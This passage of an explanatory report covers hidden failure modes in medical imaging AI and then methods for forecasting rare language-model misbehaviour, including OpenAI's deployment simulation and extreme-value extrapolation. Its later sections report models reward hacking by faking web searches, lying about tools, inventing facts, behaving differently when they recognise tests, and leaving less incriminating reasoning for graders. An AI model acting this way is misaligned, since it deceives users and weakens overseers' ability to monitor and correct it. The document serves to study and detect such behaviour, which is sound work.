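Those scores come from an old model, but newer ones can fail in the same way. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. The pneumothorax data contained 4,758 X-rays, half of them positive. Chest tubes appeared in 74% of the positive X-rays and 11% of the negative ones. A program that detected only the tubes would therefore classify 81% of the X-rays correctly but miss every untreated pneumothorax.

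Li and colleagues looked separately at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, which are the hardest to see. They adapted each model twice, once by training only a new final layer and once by also adjusting the rest of the network. The table shows two of the strongest models.

| Model and training | AUC, all X-rays | Small pneumothoraces found, with tube | Small pneumothoraces found, no tube |
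|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+, final layer | 0.964 | 94% | 48% |
| Ark+, whole network | 0.965 | 92% | 59% |
| MedImageInsights, final layer | 0.958 | 97% | 50% |
| MedImageInsights, whole network | 0.959 | 96% | 72% |

Training the whole network raised MedImageInsights' detection rate for small, untubed pneumothoraces from 50% to 72%, but raised its overall AUC by only 0.001. An owner who compared the two versions by AUC would have seen no reason to pay for the extra training.

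It is unlikely that the X-rays with tubes were simply easier to read. In another test, the models had to outline the collapsed area instead of just reporting it, and they did poorly whether or not there was a tube. However, the results for patients without tubes come from only 138 small pneumothoraces, and the 72% could plausibly be anything from 59% to 82%.

Other recent results are mixed. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays and their written reports, and five detected pneumothorax better in images with drains. The sixth is weak evidence against the pattern because it ranked pneumothorax cases worse than chance on another dataset. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained classifiers on the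 output of one of these six and found only a small gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But software had produced the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and the labels had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers checked by eye.

AUC can also hide a gap that appears once a hospital sets a threshold. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) divides patients into quarters by how likely a condition was before the X-ray. For pneumothorax, AUC was 0.862 in the least likely quarter and 0.842 in the most likely. But with one threshold for everyone, the models found 27% of the cases in the least likely quarter and 60% in the most likely. Doctors are presumably least prepared for cases in the least likely quarter, so that is where the software could have helped most.

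### Expert review of errors

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem by having a radiologist review the model's mistakes. Many of the pneumothoraces the model missed were in patients without drains. A radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, which let the researchers measure the difference in performance between patients with and without them.

With this kind of review, nobody has to guess the failing group in advance, and the expert has to label only the groups that look suspicious. But the expert has to notice a pattern, and a slight difference in image processing might be harder to spot than a drain. Rare subtypes are also easy to miss. If a subtype accounts for 1% of the model's errors, an expert who reads 50 randomly chosen errors has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

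The review also covers only the mistakes that the test labels reveal. In MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a radiologist found that only 60% of the images showing degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". If a model calls one of the others normal, the test counts that as correct and the image never reaches the reviewer.

### Slice discovery

Software can do part of the search. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before it produces an answer. Slice discovery uses these representations to look for groups with unusually high error rates:

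1. Run the test images through a network and save the representation of each one.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to put images with similar representations together.
3. Calculate the error rate in each cluster.
4. Ask an expert what the images in the worst clusters have in common.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each case to the nearest of several cluster centres. Only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so an expert comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the cause. On MURA, the same procedure barely separated the subtypes a radiologist had identified.

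In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version to a model that detects an enlarged heart. They tested the model on 22,281 chest X-rays from a collection of 223,228 with unusually detailed records. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model found.

| Range across groups | 17 groups from patient and image records | 15 discovered groups |
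|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| AUC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

In one discovered group, whose members tended to be men with a high body mass index, the model was 89% accurate but detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. It detected 48% of enlarged hearts among all men and 47% among all morbidly obese patients, so checking sex and weight separately would not have revealed the problem.

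Some of the wider range probably comes from the method. Bissoto and colleagues clustered the images partly by the model's own predictions, which tends to group images with high scores. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model flagged almost everyone as having an enlarged heart. It found 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. A cluster of high-scoring images would show this pattern even if the patients had nothing medical in common. The lowest-accuracy group was also the only one whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining patients.

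Even a real difference in performance between groups can be hard to explain. Two of the discovered groups were mostly patients with tubes or other support devices, but the model detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other, and nothing in the records explained the gap.

Clustering can also miss a failing group. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to discard variation irrelevant to the task, such as small differences in how a machine took the image. If such a difference causes errors but is missing from the representation, no clustering algorithm can recover it.

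In other cases, a model's representations contain information about a patient's group, but the groups don't form clusters. Sourget and colleagues tried to predict patients' race from the representations in their six models. A small neural network achieved an AUC of 0.67 to 0.80, while a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours reached 0.53 to 0.62. Clustering also relies on distances between images, so it would probably not have separated these patients by race.

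### Listing subtypes in advance

A hospital can instead ask specialists which subtypes matter, label them in the test data and report a score for each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but more than half of the dozen or so fractures it missed.

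Developers can also use such a list in training. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial model from Annalise that had been trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax, the kind that doesn't push the heart and windpipe to one side, was 0.981. The researchers set the limit for a clinically important drop at 0.05 and found no such drop in patients without drains, without fractures, without air under the skin, or who were not upright.

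The lead author worked for Annalise, although Oakden-Rayner was a co-author. Only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training data. Still, the result suggests that developers can avoid the drain shortcut if they label drains. The largest drop was among patients who were not upright, the only one of the four groups the model had received no labels for. Missing labels may explain that drop, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

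A list of subgroups contains only those that someone thought to include, and a new treatment can make it out of date by adding an unfamiliar device to the images. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to mark out the relevant subsets in their test data, which they can do only if someone has collected the information needed to identify them. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups and fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity.

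Subtypes also overlap, so a low score for one may be due to another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models missed more abnormalities in mammograms where the breast tissue was distorted, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities.

### Measuring the worst fraction of cases

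Clinically important failures don't always match the records that developers have, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes, so an owner may never find the right groups to test. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the worst results without using groups. The owner sorts all cases by loss, takes a chosen fraction α with the highest losses and averages them. An equivalent formula, which is more convenient for training a model, is

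CVaR = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }.

Here ℓ is the loss on a case, E is the average over all cases, and η is a threshold. The best threshold is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction of cases. Only cases with losses above the threshold contribute to the second term, each by the amount its loss exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.02 on 950 patients and 0.80 on the other 50.

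| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | (950 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.80) ÷ 1,000 | 0.059 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | (50 × 0.80) ÷ 50 | 0.80 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | (50 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.02) ÷ 100 | 0.41 |

The formula gives the same answer for the worst 10%. With η = 0.02, the 50 bad cases each exceed the threshold by 0.78, so CVaR is 0.02 + (0.05 × 0.78) ÷ 0.10 = 0.41.

Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.05 on the 950 patients and 0.30 on the 50. Its mean loss is slightly higher, at 0.0625, but its worst-5% CVaR is 0.30 instead of 0.80. Training would favour the first model if it minimised the mean and the second if it minimised this CVaR.

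A low CVaR limits the average loss of every group of at least the chosen size, including groups that nobody has thought of. If patients without chest drains make up 7% of the cases, their average loss can't be higher than the average of the worst 7% of all cases, which can't be higher than the average of the worst 5%. The same reasoning applies to any group with at least 5% of the cases. If the worst-5% CVaR is 0.30, the owner knows that no such group has an average loss above 0.30 in that data, even without knowing who belongs to it.

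### Repeated training and users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) used a close relative of CVaR to protect minority groups in systems that learn from their own users. A speech recogniser that works badly for people with a certain accent will lose many of them as users. The group then supplies less data, so the next version may work even worse for them, much as a lender's model can keep excluding a group the lender no longer serves.

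In the paper's framework, each group changes in size as follows:

next period's users = current users × share who stay + new users.

If the rates stay constant, the group's size settles at (new users) ÷ (1 − share who stay). With 1,000 new users a month, a group in which 90% stay each month levels off at 10,000 people, and one in which 80% stay levels off at 5,000. A ten-point difference in retention halves the group's size, and ordinary training then gives the smaller group less weight.

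Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Small random differences were enough to start the loop. Under ordinary training, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Their own method kept accuracy at about 80%. It minimises

η + C × √(E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²]),

where C is a constant that grows as the smallest group the owner wants to protect gets smaller. As with CVaR, cases with a loss below η have no effect. Squaring the excess gives the very worst cases even more weight. The result is again a ceiling on the average loss of every group above the chosen size.

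Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, then had 1,000 online workers copy tweets in one dialect or the other. The workers rated the software and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers used these answers to simulate repeated retraining. For African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly lower figures for Standard American English. At constant rates, that rise in retention would double the group's long-run size. But the workers were copying assigned tweets, and nobody observed real users leaving.

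### Mislabelled, scattered and unrecorded losses

A case can have a high loss because its label is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays are mislabelled, a model that reads them correctly might have a loss of 3.0 on each, compared with 0.80 on each of another 50 that show untreated pneumothoraces. The worst 5% would then consist entirely of labelling mistakes, and training on it would teach the model to reproduce them without helping the untreated patients. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that training on the worst cases conflicts with older statistical methods, which discard outliers to protect a model from bad data. The algorithm may be unable to distinguish an outlier from a member of a small minority.

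Label errors are a practical concern with medical data. One of the public collections that Pedersen and colleagues used contained a skull X-ray with labels for lung disease. An owner can at least have an expert check the labels of the worst cases before training on them, which in this example means reading 50 images.

CVaR is also pessimistic, because it allows for all the worst cases belonging to one group. If the 50 bad cases in the earlier example were spread evenly over ten groups of 100 patients, each group would have an average loss of 0.059, far below the ceiling of 0.41 that the worst-10% CVaR gives. Lowering that ceiling could make the model worse for most patients without correcting any inequality between groups.

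The problem is worse if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Any model that is wrong at least 5% of the time then has a worst-5% CVaR of 1, so the measure can't distinguish a 6% error rate from a 40% one. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, partly because the worst cases it finds may not match the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

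An owner who wants to protect smaller groups can choose a smaller fraction, but the worst 1% of 1,000 cases is only ten patients. Some losses may also be impossible to reduce. A pneumothorax may not be visible on an X-ray of a patient lying down, however much weight that case gets in training.

Finally, CVaR can't include a loss that nobody recorded. Every measure of bail decisions that relies on known outcomes has the same limit. Software generated the CXR14 labels from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist overlooked a pneumothorax, the image probably has a negative label, and a model that also misses it receives a low loss. Seah and colleagues reduced this problem by having three specialists read each X-ray, with access to the patient's later images and any CT reports.

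## OpenAI's deployment simulation: how rare a behaviour sampling can detect

A test can also miss a failure because it includes too few cases. A developer may test a new language model on thousands of questions, then release it to people who will use it many millions of times. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to estimate before release how often a new model will misbehave. Because the method relies on sampling, it can only detect behaviours common enough to appear in the sample.

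### What a clean test leaves possible

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a clean test:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves

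*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate could also be much lower, or zero, because 3 divided by the number of tests gives an upper limit, not an estimate.

A similar formula gives the chance that a rare behaviour appears at least once in *N* uses:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*pN*).

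If a behaviour occurs on average once in a million uses, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% in a million uses (*pN* = 1, so 1 − 1/e) but only 1% in 10,000 tests. In 100 million uses, it would occur about 100 times.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million uses | Chance that a test of this size contains a one-in-a-million behaviour |
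|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 3,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 300 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 95% |

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appear in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm as well as how many patients the trial included. If a grader notices only half of a model's failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 200 of the 10,000 clean tests were in Welsh, the failure rate for Welsh speakers could be as high as 1.5%.

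### Replaying past conversations

Developers often test new models on prompts chosen to be difficult. These tests are good at provoking failures, but their failure rates depend on which prompts the developer chose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its difficult prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's alternative:

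1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove the old reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
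5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

This resembles a random audit because a conversation can enter the sample whether or not the user complained, but it happens before any user has received the new model's replies.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, eleven involved harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

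### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before it released the model. It then made the simulation more realistic and on 20 April registered new forecasts, which the main analysis uses. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but Williams and colleagues say nobody on the team had looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

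OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all three models. If a behaviour really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. OpenAI adds that the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger, and the worst for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results.

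| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking, a kind of deception about web searches, would almost disappear, but that tripled too.

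Chance can't explain that error. OpenAI took about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2. At the true rate, a sample of that size would contain about 70 cases of calculator hacking, but the forecast implies only about three. The main cause seems to have been the simulated environment. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own past conversations, with the same user messages, the misbehaviour rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that most of the mismatch arose because the simulation and ChatGPT used different software to generate replies, and say they have since fixed this.

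It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation beat this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was not more accurate overall. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption for eight of them. OpenAI considers these the most important behaviours to forecast. However, selecting them favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change is always wrong by at least that factor, and an owner doesn't know before release which behaviours will change.

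### Comparison with difficult prompts

OpenAI also tests new models on prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover nine of the 11 kinds of harmful content. Over three releases, that gives 27 chances to predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

| Correct predictions of direction | Simulation | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 cases | 20 | 16 |
| The 13 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 | 7 |

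In the second row, three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned support for extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not detect a change, although the rate of such replies in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

A perfect score on difficult prompts can also give false reassurance. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent crime, whereas GPT-5.2 had failed on 7.7% of them. Williams and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4's score, based on how earlier models' test scores compared with their behaviour in real use. The simulation predicted 12.0 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4.

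The simulation gave the better rate estimate for six of the nine kinds of content. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but only in an analysis that the researchers corrected after seeing the results, and they say it should not count as confirmation.

Difficult prompts are still useful for behaviours that are too rare to appear in ordinary traffic but would do great harm. A developer that wants to know whether a model will ever help someone build a weapon can't wait for such a request to turn up in a random sample.

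### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic but behaved as if it had searched for information. This behaviour is an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers intended.

A developer that tests only for known problems has no test for a new one. Deployment simulation can find a new behaviour even if the old conversations contain no example of it, because the new model writes new replies. When Williams and colleagues ran their automatic search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found calculator hacking, so running it before release would have revealed the behaviour. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models.

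The researchers ran this search in hindsight and the behaviour was fairly common, so they call the result limited evidence that the search would find others. A similar search of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. Under the 3/*n* rule, finding nothing in a sample of that size would put the rate of any one behaviour below about 1 in 233,000. The researchers claim only that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000, a rate that would produce about 20 cases in the sample on average. Their limit is weaker because they assumed that the search might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

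### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, more tests that it recognises won't reveal the problem.

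Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 to read complete conversations in a fresh session and classify each as real use or a test. They also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for any reasoning about how others would grade or monitor it.

| Share of conversations | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
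|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classified the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasoned about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise traditional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

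These results support the claim that simulated conversations look like real ones, but they don't prove that the model behaves the same way in both. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while answering. In the standard programming and mathematics tests, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every conversation as a test, but its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. The simulation had GPT-5.2 continue its own past conversations, so these figures don't show whether a newer model would notice that it hadn't written the earlier replies.

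The problem may be growing. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it was being tested.

### The limits of the method

OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at that rate would be missing from 37% of random samples of 200,000 messages, but would occur about 500 times in 100 million. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Estimating rates that low requires extrapolation, or sampling that favours the conversations most likely to go wrong.

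Past conversations may also differ from future ones. A new tool or a major world event can change what people ask, and users may attempt harder tasks with a more capable model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over the weeks one model was in use than between that model and the next. The latest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, but they can't include requests people will make only once they have the new model.

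The forecasts also depend on the graders' accuracy. OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release, so if they miss half the cases of some behaviour both times, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate. Comparing the two rates therefore tests the simulation but doesn't reveal errors the graders make both times.

For several kinds of misbehaviour, the graders read the model's written reasoning as well as its reply. For example, they count a statement as an invented fact if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was not true. This works only while models write such things down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation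 of more than 54,000 programming tasks by OpenAI staff. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, so the improvement may well be real. But if the flags depended on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder to see.

Programming tasks are also difficult to simulate because a model may use hundreds of tools to read files, change code or contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools instead. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to pick the real session over the simulated one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close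 to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources.

### What outside auditors can do

Outside auditors don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats.

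The researchers used about 100,000 of these conversations to simulate each model, then compared the results with OpenAI's private data. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The WildChat simulations also showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the rate seen in real use.

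Auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning either. For behaviours whose graders normally read it, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the graders couldn't see it, a difference small enough to be chance. In a larger comparison of five models, the error increased most for judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty, where it was about three times as large.

WildChat is a poor guide to how models behave when they use tools or carry out long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on six behaviours related to such tasks were about 37 times as large as errors on the others. An auditor could use WildChat to look for common failures in ordinary conversation, but should not treat a clean result as evidence that a model is safe to use as a programming agent.

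WildChat can also be used to compare models from companies that can't share their users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misbehaviour. They ranked the models by the results. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, a testing tool made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI model may judge other OpenAI models leniently. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

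The agreement with Petri does not show that WildChat can detect rare, severe failures. Petri uses artificial scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that its overall scores may largely reflect more ordinary faults. A severe failure that never appeared across a model's 10,000 prompts could still occur once in every 3,333 replies.

An auditor can't tell from public data alone how far a forecast is from the rate in real use. OpenAI could measure the error only because it had the private conversations. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because it was collected from people using older OpenAI models. Other companies could run the same comparison and publish their error rates without releasing any conversations.

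## Forecasting rare language model behaviour from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure how close each query in a small test comes to causing the failure, then extrapolate from the queries that come closest.

### Elicitation probability

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single reply to it shows a given behaviour. Suppose the elicitation probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 1,000 for one query and 1 in a billion for another. A tester who samples one reply to each will almost certainly see two safe replies, although the first query is a million times more likely to produce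 a harmful one.

Many queries carry this kind of hidden risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They first collected one reply per request, with the model choosing the most likely word at each step, and then 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

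| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Counting harmful replies works for an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 but is too slow for 1 in ten million. If the behaviour is writing a specific sentence, its probability can be calculated faster. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's successive words gives the chance that the model will write it. Jones and colleagues used this method in most of their experiments, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words.

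### Three measures of risk

For a model that will receive *n* queries, Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. It describes a single query, unlike CVaR, which averages over a chosen fraction of the worst cases.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%.
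- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the *n* replies shows the behaviour, if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, and so on.

Two models with the same aggregate risk can need different remedies, as in this invented example with 10,000 queries.

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | Aggregate risk |
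|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 for every query | 0.01% | 0 | 63% |
| 63% for one query, zero for the rest | 63% | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |

The second model's developer could block the one dangerous query, but the first model's developer has no such query to block and would have to retrain the model or check its replies.

### Extending a straight line

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test.
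2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line between the score and the natural logarithm of that share.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n* and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast of worst-query risk for *n* queries.

A higher probability gives a higher score. The score has no upper limit, but converting it back always gives a probability below 100%, so the line can't produce an impossible forecast.

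The table shows two forecasts and four of the ten highest scores from an invented test of 999 queries. The usual estimate of the share for the *i*-th highest score is *i* divided by one more than the number of queries, here *i*/1,000.

| Share of queries at least this risky | ln(share) | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1,000 (tenth highest in the test) | −4.61 | −2.77 | 1 in 8.9 million |
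| 5 in 1,000 | −5.30 | −2.56 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 2 in 1,000 | −6.21 | −2.29 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (highest in the test) | −6.91 | −2.08 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −9.21 | −1.39 | 1 in 55 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −11.51 | −0.69 | 1 in 7 |

The line is ln(share) = −3.32 × score − 13.82. A tester who took one reply to each of the 999 queries would have had about a 1 in 2,400 chance of seeing any harmful reply. Yet the line predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a harmful reply about 1 time in 7.

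The same line gives the other two measures. An elicitation probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37. The line places that score at 1 query in 3.4 million, which is the forecast behaviour frequency. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for the rarest ones. In this example, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100,000 queries is about 60%.

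Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the share of cases above a high level falls by a constant factor with each equal step upwards, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. The theory also allows two other shapes, so the line must be checked against data for each model and behaviour.

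### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. For each query, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models would produce one specific harmful sentence on that topic. They split the queries into small tests of 100 to 1,000 and into simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast from the small test with the highest probability in the deployment.

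The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal model, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve and calculates the expected maximum from their mean and spread. It therefore extrapolates from ordinary queries instead of the most dangerous ones. The paper gives the average errors as logarithms, which the table converts into factors.

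| Queries in the test | Straight line, 10,000 queries | Log-normal, 10,000 queries | Straight line, 50,000 queries | Log-normal, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 141 | 126 | 157 | 177 |
| 500 | 25 | 125 | 51 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 107 | 23 | 181 |

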